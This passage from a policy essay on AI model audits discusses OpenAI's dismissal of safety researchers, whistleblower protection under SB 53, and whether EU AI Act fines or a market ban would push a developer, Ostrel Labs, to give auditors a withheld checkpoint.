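OpenAI had a legitimate reason to object to disappearing messages. Fifteen state attorneys general had asked it in August to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, so it should have wanted staff to discuss the attack where it could keep a record. The company said Signal wasn't an approved app, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that Silicon Valley treats disappearing messages as basic security. Both points can be true, but they don't show whether anyone leaked a secret.

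The dismissals can make outside investigations harder, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called those rules a key early test of the company's sincerity. The terms OpenAI announced in November for Apollo's assessors are restrictive but at least clear.

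State law offers these employees limited help. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports made to auditors who have a right of access or a contract with the developer.

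Until they do, an audit contract can name approved channels, state which subjects staff may discuss and forbid retaliation for honest answers. It could also require Ostrel to tell the auditor if it dismisses an employee who was helping with the audit, and to preserve that employee's files. Ostrel could still dismiss someone who had really leaked a secret, but the auditor wouldn't lose the evidence in their files.

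### Fines or the loss of a market

A company that thinks only about money will refuse access if the expected fine is smaller than the cost of handing over the evidence:

p × F < C

Here p is the chance of a fine, F is its size, and C is what disclosure would cost the company. Suppose the March checkpoint would reveal a fault that took Ostrel Labs two months to fix, during which it couldn't sell its models. With an annual turnover of €4 billion, it would lose about €667 million in sales. The highest possible fine on that turnover, €120 million, wouldn't deter it even if it were certain. If the group's turnover counted and the Commission imposed the full €6 billion, a chance of about 11 per cent would be enough to deter it.

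Real companies also care about their reputations and customers, and their managers have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. The calculation still shows that a maximum fine that sounds large can be small compared with the cost of delaying a release.

Losing the EU market could cost Ostrel much more. If a quarter of its turnover came from the EU, a sales ban would cost it €120 million in about 44 days, and the loss would keep growing until Ostrel complied. A ban would therefore put pressure on Ostrel to comply, as a daily penalty would if one were available. The threat of delisting seems to have had a similar effect in the dispute over Chinese audit papers.

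*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that doesn't comply can be fined under Article 101. The Commission can ask for risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the clause on withdrawal doesn't mention an evaluation. The Commission could therefore argue that a model it can't evaluate shouldn't stay on the market. Ostrel could reasonably object that withdrawal would be disproportionate if only one old checkpoint were missing.

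A ban also hurts European businesses that have built products on the model, so the threat is less believable when the model is widely used. The American government would probably object, as it did to the fine on X. Some developers might leave the EU, and Meta has already kept some of its models out because of EU rules. The threat is weakest for a model that a developer uses only internally, since there are no sales to stop.

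If Ostrel withheld the March checkpoint, the Commission could start by asking it to stop selling agents that can act on the open internet, while customers kept access to the ordinary chatbot. This would put pressure on the part of the business that the missing evidence concerns, and a court would be more likely to find it proportionate than a ban on the whole model.
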